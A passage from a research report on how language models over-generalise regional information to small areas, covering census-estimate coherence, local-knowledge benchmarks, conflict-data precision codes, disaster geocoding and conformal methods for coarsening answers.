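Shah and colleagues propose that the models pull each answer towards a typical size for the type of area in the question. In an extreme case, a model would answer 1,200 for every block group and 3,600 for every tract. The block-group answers would add up to the tract answer in a tract with three block groups, but they would total 2,400 (a third too low) in a tract with two and 6,000 (67% too high) in a tract with five. The models' actual answers followed a milder version of this pattern.

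A model that can't tell a large block group from a small one will usually make smaller errors by estimating close to the typical size than by guessing at extremes. Statisticians call this shrinkage and use it deliberately when local data are scarce.

Shah and colleagues measured the pull by comparing the logarithms of the answers with the logarithms of the true counts. The slope shows how proportional differences in the true counts carry over to the answers, and a slope of 1 would mean no pull. Across the 89 block groups of the first study, the slope was 0.59 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.35 for Grok 4.7. A tenfold difference in true population became about a fourfold difference in GPT-6.1 Sol's answers and a 2.2-fold difference in Grok 4.7's.

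The calibration slope measures the reverse relationship, which is how much the true counts differ when a model's answers differ. It is above 1 if the model has pulled its answers too close together and below 1 if it has not pulled them close enough. The slope was 0.63 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.80 for Grok 4.7, although the latter's uncertainty range just includes 1. When two of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers differed tenfold, the true populations typically differed only about fourfold. The slope was below 1 in eight of the nine settings, so most models gave estimates that differed more between block groups than their knowledge justified. Pulling the answers together less might make them add up better, but it would probably make the individual estimates worse.

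Both slopes can be below 1 because the answers also contain errors unrelated to size. The product of the two slopes is the square of the correlation between the logarithms of the answers and the counts, which puts the correlation at about 0.61 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.53 for Grok 4.7. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers varied almost as widely as the true populations, but it often gave the high and low figures to the wrong places.

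Ordinary regressions produce the same mismatch. Shah and colleagues estimated each area from the facts in the prompts, using regressions fitted to the county's other areas. With only a typical size for each level, the regressions had a median coherence error of 27.3%. Adding land area, location or the community's name lowered the error to between 12.3% and 16.8%, similar to that of the better language models. The regressions' estimates also fell short in tracts with two block groups and overshot in those with five.

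This shows that the pull alone can cause such a mismatch, but not that it is the only cause in the models. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the measured pull predicts the excess in tracts with four or five block groups almost exactly. For Grok 4.7, it predicts a 1% shortfall in tracts with two block groups, but the actual shortfall was 13%.

One could also judge the mismatch leniently. Probability theory requires estimates to add up only if they use the same information, and the question about a tract did not mention how many block groups it had. For the 60 tracts with a single block group, "tract" and "block group" are both true descriptions, but each reasonably suggests a different size to someone who knows little else. Even so, a planner who maps the answers still has two population estimates for the same area.

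### Three ways to make the levels agree

The first repair, reconciliation, happens after the model answers. It sets the tract's figure halfway between the tract answer and the sum of the block groups, then scales the block groups to match. For Grok 4.7's answers about Tract 6609, the new total is (5,821 + 4,446)/2, or about 5,134, and each block group grows by 15%. This makes the tract's figure worse, because the original was nearly right. Over the 30 tracts, however, reconciliation lowered the median tract error in all nine settings, by 2.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

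A simpler repair is to discard the tract answer and use the sum of the block-group answers. The third approach is to ask for the tract and block-group figures together in one prompt. Shah and colleagues compared these approaches on half of the second study's tracts, which they had set aside for this comparison. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's typical error for population as a factor, so 1.20 means the answer was typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.20.

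| Method | Tracts | Block groups |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions, no repair | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Average of 12 answers about the tract | 1.19 | not applicable |
| One prompt for all levels | 1.19 | 1.26 |
| Reconciliation | 1.15 | 1.23 |
| Sum of the block groups | 1.14 | 1.20 |

Asking about the tract 12 times barely helped, because averaging removes random variation but not bias. Asking about each block group separately let the model use different knowledge about each one, and some of the errors cancelled in the sum. The sum also benefits from the number of block groups, which the tract question didn't include. To separate the two advantages, Shah and colleagues multiplied that number by the model's own county-wide average for a block group. This rule was less accurate than the sum for all three models, so the individual block-group answers contained useful information.

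The sum also beat the single prompt at both levels for all three models, for both people and housing units. Shah and colleagues had made no formal prediction about these simple repairs, so the ranking needs confirmation elsewhere. A more elaborate correction, which they had specified in advance, did not reliably beat the simple repairs.

With the single prompt, the block-group figures added up almost perfectly to the tract total. The models set a total for the tract and divided it among the block groups, often in proportion to land area. In the first study, this made the block-group estimates less accurate in four of the five settings that Shah and colleagues tested. An even split of the model's own total was at least as accurate in all five. For GPT-5.4, the median error was 38.2%, compared with 30.8% for an even split.

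When figures for block groups add up neatly, the model may have divided one figure for a larger area among them, even though the table looks like a set of separate local estimates. The total can also be right while the block-group figures are wrong.

### Groups of people instead of areas

The same kind of inconsistency appears when the parts are groups of people. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues, 2026) tested models against the law of total probability, which requires the figure for a population to equal the average over its groups, weighted by their size. Suppose 60% of a town's residents are under 50. If 30% of these younger residents and 70% of the older ones support a new tax, support in the whole town must be 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 70%, or 46%. A model that gives those figures for the groups but 55% for the town is inconsistent.

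Wolf and colleagues repeatedly split populations in two, asked models about the resulting groups and combined the answers. The combined answers often differed from the models' direct answers about the whole population. In tests where a model answered as a person of a given description, the combined answers were often closer to data from real people than the direct answers were. Wolf and colleagues call this pattern the macro fallacy. They conclude that models contain relevant information about groups but don't reliably use it when they answer about the whole population.

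In a test of cause and effect in *Latent Coherence* (2026), for example, two models gave every component probability correctly, but their direct answers were wrong because they ignored a factor that influenced both cause and outcome.

The sum of block groups worked for a similar reason, and Shah and colleagues draw the same parallel. But neither result means that people should trust a model more about a small area than about a large one. When a sum is more accurate than a direct answer, the parts together contain useful information, but any single part can still be badly wrong. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol's answer for the third block group of Tract 6609 was less than half the Census Bureau's figure.

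### Over-generalisation can add up perfectly

A model could pass this test and still over-generalise. If it is given a report that 20% of a county is under water and outputs "20%" for every tract and block group, its estimates are coherent, but each one repeats the regional figure.

Shah and colleagues included a baseline that works this way without a language model. It estimates each area's population by multiplying its land area by the county's average density, about 2,156 people per square kilometre. For Tract 6609, which covers 1.811 square kilometres, that gives about 3,900 people, whereas the Census Bureau's figure is 5,631. The baseline's coherence error is always zero, but its median error for the 30 tracts was 62%, compared with 15.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 16.7% for Grok 4.7.

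Across the nine settings, those with lower coherence errors tended to be more accurate about tracts (a rank correlation of 0.83). The check can therefore help compare models where no published data exist. It is only a rough guide to which individual tracts a model has wrong. For Grok 4.7, a threshold of 10% flagged nine of the ten tracts where the model was off by more than 20%, but it also flagged about nine of the other 20.

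One condition in the first study was closer to a regional report. Shah and colleagues put a model's own estimate for a tract into each question about a block group in that tract, without saying how many block groups the tract had. This did not make the answers more coherent for any of the three models. GPT-5.4 always divided the total by about three, the average number of block groups per tract in Cook County. For a tract with five block groups, such answers add up to about 67% more than the total in the prompt.

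## Counties, city venues and Detroit streets: tests of local knowledge

Without a document to work from, a language model has to rely on stored knowledge, and for most small areas it has little. It may then decline to answer, guess, or give a figure that belongs to a wider area. Only the last resembles spatial over-generalisation, but an ordinary accuracy score does not distinguish it from a wild guess.

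Suppose the median household income is $48,000 in one county and $70,000 across its state. Answers of $31,000 and $69,000 for the county would both be wrong, but a model that gave $69,000 may have used the state's figure. One such answer could be a coincidence, so a tester would need many counties. If the model gives higher figures for counties in richer states than for equally poor counties in poorer states, it is drawing on the state's income level.

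Researchers have recently tested what language models know about counties, neighbourhoods and block groups. All the studies found gaps in the models' local knowledge, but few measured the wider pattern that a model might have used instead.

### Questions about 526 counties

*LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested 13 models, including two versions with web search, on 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. Here the county is the small area, and the state or country is the wider one. Official statistics were the source for 6,120 of the questions, which cover 34 facts about each of 180 counties. Half of these questions ask for a number, such as median household income, and half compare two counties.

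The other questions came from local Reddit forums (4,000) and local news (4,662). OpenAI's o3 model turned posts and articles into questions with short factual answers, and a second model rejected those that were subjective, unverifiable or not really local. One question summarises a 2020 news report about glaciers in Montana and asks when a monitoring programme began work on one of them (the answer is 2005).

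A numerical answer counted as correct if it was within 2% of the true figure. GPT-4o-mini judged the other answers and agreed with human judges in 96% of 200 sampled cases. The table gives percentages for some of the models.

| Model | Correct, non-numerical | Correct, numerical | Numerical questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.8 | 6.2 | 39.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0 | 6.2 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4.1 with web search | 35.6 | 15.5 | 92.0 |
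| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 12.8 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 56.8 | 12.8 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7 | 7.1 | 97.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 27.3 | 6.6 | 77.0 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. GPT-4.1 answered every numerical question and GPT-4o only two-fifths of them, yet both scored 6.2%. If that score counts unanswered questions as wrong, GPT-4o was right about 16% of the time when it answered and GPT-4.1 only 6% of the time, so GPT-4.1 gave many more wrong figures without getting more right.

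Web search more than doubled GPT-4.1's score on numerical questions but lowered its score on non-numerical ones by 11.4 percentage points. With search, GPT-4.1 left 7.1% of the non-numerical questions unanswered, which can't account for the whole drop, so it must also have given more wrong answers. Gao and colleagues report that search improved Gemini by 13.6 points, but they compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with search to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash without it. With search, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 4.3 points on the non-numerical questions and nothing on the numerical ones.

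Larger models were not reliably better. Four versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 14 to 235 billion weights, scored within a point of each other on the non-numerical questions. Gao and colleagues infer that current model designs are poorly suited to local reasoning. A simpler explanation is that very little has been written about most counties, so a larger model has hardly anything more to learn.

These results are evidence that the models lack local knowledge, but they don't show that the models substituted a state or national figure. Under the 2% rule, $50,000 and $70,000 are equally wrong when the true figure is $48,000. Gao and colleagues could look for substitution in their existing data by checking whether the wrong answers cluster around each state's average. The questions that compare two counties would also help, because a model that gave both counties the state's figure would have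 no basis for saying which was higher. However, these questions aren't scored separately in the main results.

Gao and Thebault-Spieker (2026), in *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?*, used a similar set of over 12,000 questions to examine where models lack local knowledge. Models did better for urban areas than for rural ones on questions from news articles, but the order reversed on questions from social media. Gao and Thebault-Spieker suggest that models handle the slang and conversational style of dense cities poorly. More text about a place therefore doesn't guarantee better answers about it, and a test based only on news would miss the reversal.

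### Restaurants that don't exist, and real ones that models ignore

Restaurant recommendations test knowledge on a finer scale. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* tested five models by asking each for ten restaurants near each of 304 neighbourhoods in Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. The study repeated each request for 320 invented users, who differed in age, sex, income and whether they lived nearby. On average, 31.1% of the names matched no venue in the study's listings for the area.

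The models invented more names in neighbourhoods where restaurants had fewer visitors and fewer Yelp reviews. They also invented more where fewer residents had a degree. After allowing for these differences, the models invented more names in richer neighbourhoods. The researchers suggest that affluent areas may have more small restaurants that locals know but few people write about. This result fits a shortage of information better than a general bias against poor neighbourhoods.

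The invention rate was lower in newer models, falling from 35.2% for GPT-4o-mini to 24.3% for GPT-6 Luna, and from 31.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 23.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Giving GPT-6 Luna web search barely changed which neighbourhoods had the highest rates. The correlation between its rates with and without search was 0.88 across neighbourhoods.

An "invented" name in this study could belong to a real restaurant on the other side of the city, because the listings for each neighbourhood covered only a 5 km radius around its centre. A model that knew nothing about a quiet district might well list famous downtown restaurants, which would be a clear case of substituting a citywide pattern for a local one. The score doesn't distinguish these restaurants from made-up ones, but matching the failed names against listings for the whole city could.

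The 5 km radius can also hide cases where a model substitutes a well-known place for a local one. The circle covers 79 square kilometres, far more than most city neighbourhoods, so one downtown restaurant can count as a correct local answer for many neighbourhoods around it.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models a list of 100 real restaurants in each area and told them to choose ten. The rate at which the models invented restaurants fell to 0.0%. A verified list therefore works well for a system that only needs to avoid naming places that don't exist.

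The list did much less to reduce the share of restaurants that the models left out. When the models answered from stored knowledge, they never mentioned 94.2% of the real venues in an area to any of the 320 users. When given the list, they still never chose 41.5%. Chance can't explain this, because random choices would have given each restaurant about 32 recommendations. But a high figure isn't a fault in itself, since a recommender that suggested the ten best restaurants to everyone would leave out 90%.

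The models were much more likely to recommend restaurants with many Yelp reviews, but a high rating made little difference. All five ignored the same 18.8% of the restaurants on the lists, whereas the figure would have been 2.0% if their choices had been unrelated. They seem to have relied on how widely people discuss a restaurant online, which is a poor guide to whether it is good or suits the user.

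Here the models seem to substitute fame for quality rather than a region for a small area. The results are also evidence against the simplest form of regional substitution. A model that fell back on national patterns could safely name a McDonald's almost anywhere, but in a simulation where 10% of dining decisions followed the models' choices, McDonald's and other big chains lost visits and independent restaurants gained them. The request for a recommendation may itself have steered the models away from fast food, however.

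Given almost no information about each user, the models relied on what they associate with the user's income group. They chose from the same lists for everyone, but a typical transaction cost more than twice as much at the restaurants they gave the highest-income users as at those they gave the lowest-income users. Some of that difference is reasonable, since richer people can afford more, but a gap of about $13 remained when the researchers stated the same budget for everyone.

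### How Detroit looks to residents and to outsiders

*Nationally representative, locally misaligned* (Bollen, Higton Durrant and Sands, 2025) gives the clearest sign that models substitute a wide-area view for a local one. The researchers collected 85 street-level photographs of Detroit and asked people and models how wealthy, safe and disorderly each area looked. Unlike the studies of counties and restaurants, this one measured both local and national views, so a model's answers could be compared with each.

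In the national sample, 800 Americans each rated three photographs, and in the local sample, 2,430 Detroit residents each rated one. According to ICPSR's *Detecting biases in GenAI models' perceptions of urban neighborhoods* (2026), the residents belong to a panel that particularly tries to reach underrepresented groups. Each photograph received about 28 ratings per question from each sample and 30 from each model.

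Bollen and colleagues tested five models and focus on GPT-4o, whose ratings came closest to the human ones. The table shows the correlation between GPT-4o's average ratings and those of each sample across the 85 photographs.

| Question | National sample | Detroit residents |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Safety, day and night | 0.80 to 0.83 | 0.58 to 0.60 |
| Disorder | 0.80 to 0.83 | 0.16 |

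GPT-4o ranked the photographs much as Americans in general did. It also agreed fairly well with residents on wealth, but its ranking on disorder was almost uncorrelated with theirs. The other models showed the same pattern, usually with weaker correlations.

The gap seems to reflect living in Detroit more than race. About three-quarters of the city's residents are Black, but Bollen and colleagues found that Black Detroiters rated the photographs more like other Detroiters than like Black Americans nationally.

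A weak correlation can also come from noise in the residents' ratings. If residents disagreed more among themselves, an average of 28 ratings would be less stable, and any rater would match it less well. Correlating the average ratings from two random halves of the residents would show how much of the gap this noise explains.

GPT-4o's actual ratings also matched the national sample's less closely than their order did. It rated wealth significantly lower than the national sample did for 67% of the photographs, and significantly lower than residents did for 38%. Its daytime safety ratings fell below the national average for 39% of photographs and differed from the residents' average, in either direction, for 29%. On these two questions its ratings were, if anything, closer to the residents'. For safety at night they were closer to the national sample's. GPT-4o rated 19% of the photographs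 as safer than the national sample did, and 52% as safer than residents did. These counts also depend on how much people disagreed with one another, because disagreement makes a significant difference harder to detect.

Bollen and colleagues then told GPT-4o to answer as someone who lives in Detroit. Its correlations with residents' ratings hardly changed, at 0.15 for disorder and 0.59 to 0.60 for safety, but its ratings of wealth and safety evidently dropped. It rated 55% of the photographs as significantly poorer than residents did, up from 38%. It rated 38% as less safe by day, up from 11%, and 16% as safer at night, down from 52%.

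The instruction therefore made GPT-4o portray the whole city as poorer and more dangerous, but did not help it identify the streets that residents worry about. The model may have applied Detroit's reputation to every photograph, which would be close to spatial over-generalisation. This would also resemble the satellite tests, in which the name of a struck place led models to report damage in intact scenes. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have been imitating a pessimistic resident. Naming the city without assigning a role, and assigning the role of a resident of another city, would help distinguish these explanations.

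The main result is also ambiguous. Most people in the national sample had presumably never seen these streets, so they judged from the photograph and from general ideas about what a safe or neglected street looks like. A model has to do much the same, so the two may agree because both are outsiders, not because the model learned a "national view" and applied it to Detroit. Residents can know that a tidy street is dangerous at night, or that an overgrown lot is a community garden. Under either explanation, someone who uses the ratings in place of a residents' survey gets answers that look like information about Detroit but mostly reflect how outsiders see it.

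### One set of assumptions for four cities

Models can also apply general ideas about how a place's characteristics relate to one another. To test this, Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?*, asked models how people in a block group move around, including how far they range and how long their trips last. They compared the answers with 2021 phone-location data for 8,756 block groups around Atlanta, Los Angeles, Miami and San Francisco.

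The prompts named the metropolitan area and described each block group's income, racial make-up, density, public transport and other characteristics, but didn't identify the block group. The models therefore couldn't use anything they had learned about a particular neighbourhood. They had to use the description to decide whether each one would fall in the lowest, middle or highest third of its metropolitan area.

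Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The best language model for each task averaged 43.5%, and the best conventional statistical model, trained on other block groups in the same metropolitan area, averaged 58.0%. The descriptions thus contained useful information, but the language models achieved only about two-fifths of the locally trained models' improvement over guessing.

Abrar and colleagues asked the models whether each characteristic raises or lowers mobility, to see what assumptions lay behind their earlier answers. They focused on Google's Gemma-3-27B, which had been the most accurate language model in 20 of the 32 tasks. Its answers barely varied across seven measures of mobility and four cities. They linked a larger Black share of the population to lower mobility in all 25 cases with a clear trend. They linked a larger Asian share to higher mobility, also in all 25 cases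 with a clear trend, but the regressions on phone data showed the opposite in 27 of 28 cases.

Here a general assumption did replace the local evidence. The assumption is about how two traits are related, so it is closer to Robinson's problem than to a claim about how badly one ZIP code flooded.

The evidence that Gemma failed to adapt to each city is weaker. In the regressions, the effect of the Asian share also had the same sign in almost every city, so Gemma got the sign wrong rather than ignoring differences between cities. The prompt also told Gemma to classify each characteristic as helping or restricting movement and then apply that rule to the block group, which almost guaranteed clear trends within a city. And the regressions estimate the effect of each characteristic with the others held constant, which the prompt didn't ask Gemma to do. Characteristics whose real effect changes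 from one city to another would be the most revealing test.

### Neighbouring areas that look too much alike

If a model replaces local detail with a wider pattern, a map of its answers should look smoother than a map of the true values. *Enhancing the Socioeconomic Understanding of Foundation Models with Urban Mobility* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this smoothing in GPT-5.4's income estimates for block groups in Boston, Chicago and New York. The prompts gave each block group's coordinates, some of its businesses, and a summary of where its residents go and who visits. GPT-5.4 placed the broad rich and poor districts correctly but gave neighbouring block groups similar incomes even where their actual incomes differed.

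Its estimates had rank correlations with census incomes of 0.42 in Boston, 0.47 in New York and 0.56 in Chicago. They are informative, but a planner using them to find a poor block group inside a rich district could easily miss it.

Guo and colleagues inferred the smoothing from maps rather than measuring it, and substitution is only one possible cause. Neighbouring block groups have nearly the same coordinates and often similar businesses, so their prompts were alike. When a model is uncertain, its estimates may also all shift towards a typical value, as Shah and colleagues found for population in Cook County. That would make a map smoother even if the model used no information about neighbouring areas. The census incomes for block groups are survey estimates, so some of the contrasts on the census map may be sampling error.

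Some smoothing is reasonable. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that nearby places often share characteristics, which can support an inference about a place that few people have described. Researchers could settle whether GPT-5.4 smoothed too much by calculating Moran's *I*, the measure of clustering that Xiao and colleagues applied to the Houston errors, for both the estimates and the census incomes. A much higher value for the estimates would confirm that it did. To find the cause, they could then change the businesses listed for one block group, keep its coordinates fixed, and see whether the estimate follows the local details or stays close to those of neighbouring block groups.

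## Matching each claim to the area its evidence covers

A language model can avoid making claims about areas smaller than its evidence covers only if the request shows the area for each piece of evidence. News reports and posts rarely include this information. Researchers who compile databases of armed conflict face the same difficulty, because many reports of violence name only a province or a country. They partly address this by giving every event a precision code, which shows how exactly its location is known.

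### Location codes in conflict databases

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden publishes a dataset of deadly incidents in conflicts around the world since 1989. Each incident has one pair of coordinates, even when the sources are vague about where it happened, and a code for how well the coders know the location. The first two columns of the table follow Högbladh (2026), in *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook*. The third column gives the smallest unit in which a user can reasonably count an incident with that code.

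| Code | What the coders know | Smallest unit for counting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The village or town | Village or town |
| 2 | A named place up to 25 km away | District, unless a border is close |
| 3 | The district or municipality | District |
| 4 | The province or state | Province |
| 5 | A long or vague feature, such as a river, a border or an informal region | Often only the country |
| 6 | The country | Country |
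| 7 | An estimated position at sea or in the air | None |

Without the code, the coordinates would mislead readers. When only the province of an incident is known, the coders choose a point to represent the whole province, typically its centre. The dataset gives that point to six decimal places of a degree, or about 11 centimetres on the ground. On a map, it looks the same as the point for an incident in a known village.

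Suppose a province has 100 incidents, of which 60 are located to a town (code 1), 25 only to a district (code 3) and 15 only to the province (code 4). An analyst who compares towns should use only the first 60. One who compares districts can use 85, and only the total for the province can include all 100. If the analyst leaves the 15 province-level incidents in a comparison of districts, they are all assigned to the same central point, and the district containing that point seems far more violent than it was. Croicu's *Enhancing geospatial precision in conflict data* reports that up to a quarter of the observations in datasets like Uppsala's have arbitrary locations of this kind.

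ACLED, an organisation that records political violence and protests, uses three codes to show how precisely it knows an event's location. Code 1 means a particular town, code 2 a place near a town or a small part of a region, and code 3 a larger region. For code 3, if the sources give no more specific location, the coders place the event in the provincial capital, so a user who overlooks the code could mistake rural violence for violence in the city. The IATI standard, which aid donors use to publish information about their projects, has separate codes for locations where a capital is only assumed.

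The codes are of limited use for questions about neighbourhoods. Uppsala's coders never record anything smaller than a village or town, even if the sources name a street. ACLED divides some large cities into districts, but an event somewhere in Mosul and an event in Mosul's Old City both get code 1. Anyone comparing districts has to read the location name as well as the code.

The codes also grade only the location, not the death count. If a report gives 30 deaths in three towns, Uppsala's system creates three events with 10 deaths each. The coders know the towns but not how many people died in each, so the 10 is an inference. When there are too few deaths to divide, as with two deaths in three towns, the system records one event for the smallest area that contains all three towns and gives it a coarser code. A language model should handle a vague report in much the same way, by keeping the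 fact but applying it to a wider area.

### Finding the place that was hit

To apply such codes automatically, a system first has to work out which place a report describes. Listing every place name isn't enough, because some names only give the wider area. After the 2018 wildfires in Greece, for example, one post gave the death toll in the coastal town of Mati and added hashtags for Athens and Greece. Of these three places, a rescue team would need only Mati to locate the fire damage.

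In *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts*, Hameed, Ranathunga and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to distinguish places that had suffered an impact from other places named in posts. Annotators went through 1,461 posts about 19 disasters and marked 1,831 of the 2,649 places named (69%) as having suffered an impact.

The usual score for such a task is F1, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. Precision is the share of the places on the model's list that were affected, and recall is the share of the affected places that made the list. Training raised the model's F1 only from 0.73 to 0.74, but the model listed fewer unaffected places and missed more affected ones. Precision rose from 0.65 to 0.77, while recall fell from 0.83 to 0.70. This trade is useful for avoiding over-generalisation, though a rescue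 service might not want to miss 30% of the affected places.

The trained model's F1 of 0.74 can be compared with the score from a crude rule that calls every named place affected. A program that found every place name and applied this rule would have a precision of about 0.69 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.82. But no real program finds every name. The best one that Hameed and colleagues tested on the simpler task of finding place names had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.92. If it called every place it found affected, its F1 would be roughly 0.69, assuming it finds affected and unaffected places equally well. The trained model does somewhat better, but the problem remains unsolved. On posts about an earthquake in Pakistan, where only half of the named places were affected, versions trained on other disasters scored 0.55 at best.

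Some of the errors come from the scoring, which gives no credit for "Jatlaan" when the annotators marked "Jatlaan Canal". Others come from confusing larger and smaller areas, the problem this report examines. When a post named a city, its province and its country, the model often picked the wrong level.

Even a model that extracted place names perfectly would return only a region when a report names only a region. One example in Hameed and colleagues' prompt is a post about deaths in the Kerala floods, for which the correct output is "Kerala", an entire Indian state. *MONITRS* (2025), a dataset that pairs news articles with satellite images of disasters, uses a stricter prompt. The model must leave out states and countries unless the disaster affected the whole of them, and answer "no" if an article names no specific location. This keeps vague places off the map but loses the information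 that something happened in the state. Keeping "Kerala" with a code for its size would preserve the report without making it look local.

### From a name to a shape on the map

Next, the system has to turn the name into an area. *Subnational Geocoding of Global Disasters Using Large Language Models* (Ronco, Delforge and colleagues, 2025) did this for 14,215 disasters from 2000 to 2024 in EM-DAT, an international disaster database that describes locations in free text. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the names in each record into provinces, municipalities and towns. A program then looked up each name separately in GADM (a set of administrative boundaries), OpenStreetMap and Wikidata.

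Each location receives a reliability score from 0 to 4. The score is higher when more sources contain the place, when its GADM and OpenStreetMap boundaries overlap more, and when Wikidata's location falls inside those boundaries. The two sets of boundaries overlapped by 86.5% on average, and almost 98% of the areas taken from GADM touched the area that people had mapped by hand for the same disaster.

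The maps matched less well for whole disasters. Ronco and colleagues measured the match using the Jaccard index, which is the area two maps share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. If each map covers 100 square kilometres and they share 80, the index is 80/120, or 0.67. The median was 0.66 for their GADM version and 0.80 for an older dataset that relied on more manual work. Changes in boundaries or errors in the manual maps may explain some of the gap.

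The reliability score measures how well the sources agree on where a place is, not how much of that place the disaster hit. Harris County would probably get a top score for Hurricane Harvey because its location is undisputed, but the record would still contain nothing about any one ZIP code. In Ronco and colleagues' dataset, 55% of the records are no more specific than a province or state. A system therefore needs both the reliability score and a code for the size of the area, and shouldn't merge them into one "confidence" value.

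Cleaning place names can also change the area they cover. The example in GPT-4o's prompt contains "Northern Nova Iguaçu", part of a Brazilian municipality, but the sample answer gives only "Nova Iguaçu". This does no harm in that record because the text also lists the whole municipality. In other records, dropping "northern" would turn a report about one end of a municipality into a shape that covers all of it, and anyone looking up a southern neighbourhood would find it inside the disaster area.

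Flood records also need a field for how much of the named area flooded, which conflict data can mostly do without. A killing happens at one spot, so "in the province" can only mean somewhere in it, but "flooding in the county" can mean somewhere, everywhere or a certain share. The field should record which of these the reporter wrote, or that the wording leaves it open.

### Supplying local data, gaps included

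Getting better evidence is more effective than handling poor evidence carefully. In *Empowering LLM Agents with Geospatial Awareness*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built a program that collects local data about a wildfire before a language model receives the question. The program groups satellite-detected hot spots that lie within 3 km of one another and draws an outline around each group. It then queries a database for the people living inside the outline, the nearest fire stations, the vegetation and the weather. The model receives the results as a short text with fixed fields and units.

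The design has two features worth copying. The program starts from an outline, so it could print the area each figure describes beside that figure. It also marks a field without data as "NA" instead of zero. In a flood, "resident reports: 0" and "resident reports: NA" should lead to different answers, although even a true zero is weak evidence of no flooding where people rarely report it, as the street-flooding data from New York showed.

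Chen, Li and colleagues tested the system on five Californian wildfires from 2020. The models forecast the daily number of firefighters and the daily cost, and for every fire the lowest error on each came from a language model rather than the physical formula or small neural network used for comparison. This is encouraging for budgeting, but personnel and cost are totals for a whole fire, so the results don't show whether the data supported the models' statements about particular places.

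### Checking that the answer stays within the evidence

Good local data help only if the model sticks to them. In Perez's benchmark, a model uses a brief about a neighbourhood to answer two ordinary questions, then gets a third that contains a false premise. The third answer earns one point for rejecting the premise on the basis of the brief, half a point for hedging, and nothing for accepting it. Perez ran every conversation ten times.

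In the Chicago question, the premise was that supermarkets were within an easy walk, though the brief listed none. Across all the models, the answers earned 65% of the possible points. In the Paris question, the premise was that a very dense district was calm and low-density, and the answers earned 43%. In the Hanoi question, the premise was that hardly anyone lived in the Old Quarter because it was a commercial and tourist area, though the brief listed more than 40,000 residents per square kilometre. The answers to that question earned only 14%.

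Hanoi is the most relevant case for spatial over-generalisation. The models' instructions included a general warning that the resident count can be very low in commercial districts. Many models restated this warning as a fact about the particular district and attributed it to the brief, even though it contradicted a local figure they had been given. The warning was about a type of district rather than a region, but applying it to one place in this way is the same form of mistake.

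This result suggests that labels may not fix the problem, because a note such as "this report covers the whole county" is also a general caveat, which a model might turn into "this report confirms flooding here". A correct first answer doesn't guarantee correct later ones either. Llama-3.1-8B wrote twice that the brief listed no supermarket, then accepted the user's supermarkets in eight of ten runs. Newer models may do better. Google's Gemma 4 scored about 23 of 30 points across the three cities, compared with 4 for Gemma 3 at the same size. In the satellite tests by Chen and colleagues, a blunt instruction to use only the evidence made models miss much of the real damage.

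Perez labels claims by source and correctness, which gives four groups. Regional reports would need a fifth group for claims that come from the supplied evidence but apply it to the wrong area.

### Letting the answer become coarser

When the evidence is coarse, a model can refuse to answer, or it can give a vaguer but true answer. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) studied the second option in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*. They scored answers at several levels of detail, so that the right year earns credit even if the question asked for a date. They also proposed sampling several answers, then giving the most specific answer consistent with all of them. If the samples name three different streets in one town, the answer is the town. The method raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average under this scoring.

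Their questions concerned stored knowledge, but agreement between samples is a weak guide when a model reads a county-wide report. A model that takes 40% from the report will probably give 40% every time. Because the samples agree, the answer stays specific even though the figure is for the whole county. Repeated sampling failed in the satellite tests for much the same reason.

Conformal methods are more demanding, because they check a model's confidence against its past record. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) used one in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* to remove doubtful claims from an answer until the rest reached a chosen level of accuracy. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, had a model replace precise claims with vaguer ones. This idea can be adapted to nested areas. For example, a system asked where a levee broke could name a block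 group, a census tract or a county, or make no claim.

1. For each question, sample many answers and find the most common block group. The confidence in that block group is the share of samples that fall inside it. The tract and the county around it get their shares in the same way, so confidence never falls as the area grows.
2. Collect *n* past questions with known answers. For each one, write down *r*, the highest confidence that the system gave to a wrong area, or 0 if no area was wrong.
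3. Choose the error rate *α* that users will accept. Sort the *r* values and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Call it *t*.
4. For a new question, name the smallest area whose confidence is above *t*. If no area qualifies, make no claim.

With 19 past questions and an error rate of 10%, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. Suppose the 18th smallest *r* is 0.84, and the new question has confidences of 0.58 for the block group, 0.75 for the tract and 0.97 for the county. The system names the county, because only its confidence is above 0.84. If users accept an error rate of 20%, the position is 16. If the 16th smallest *r* is 0.62, the system can name the tract, because 0.75 is above 0.62.

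The guarantee holds if the new question resembles the past ones. Its *r* is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being no higher than *t*. When *r* is no higher than *t*, every wrong area has a confidence of *t* or less, so the system won't name any of them.

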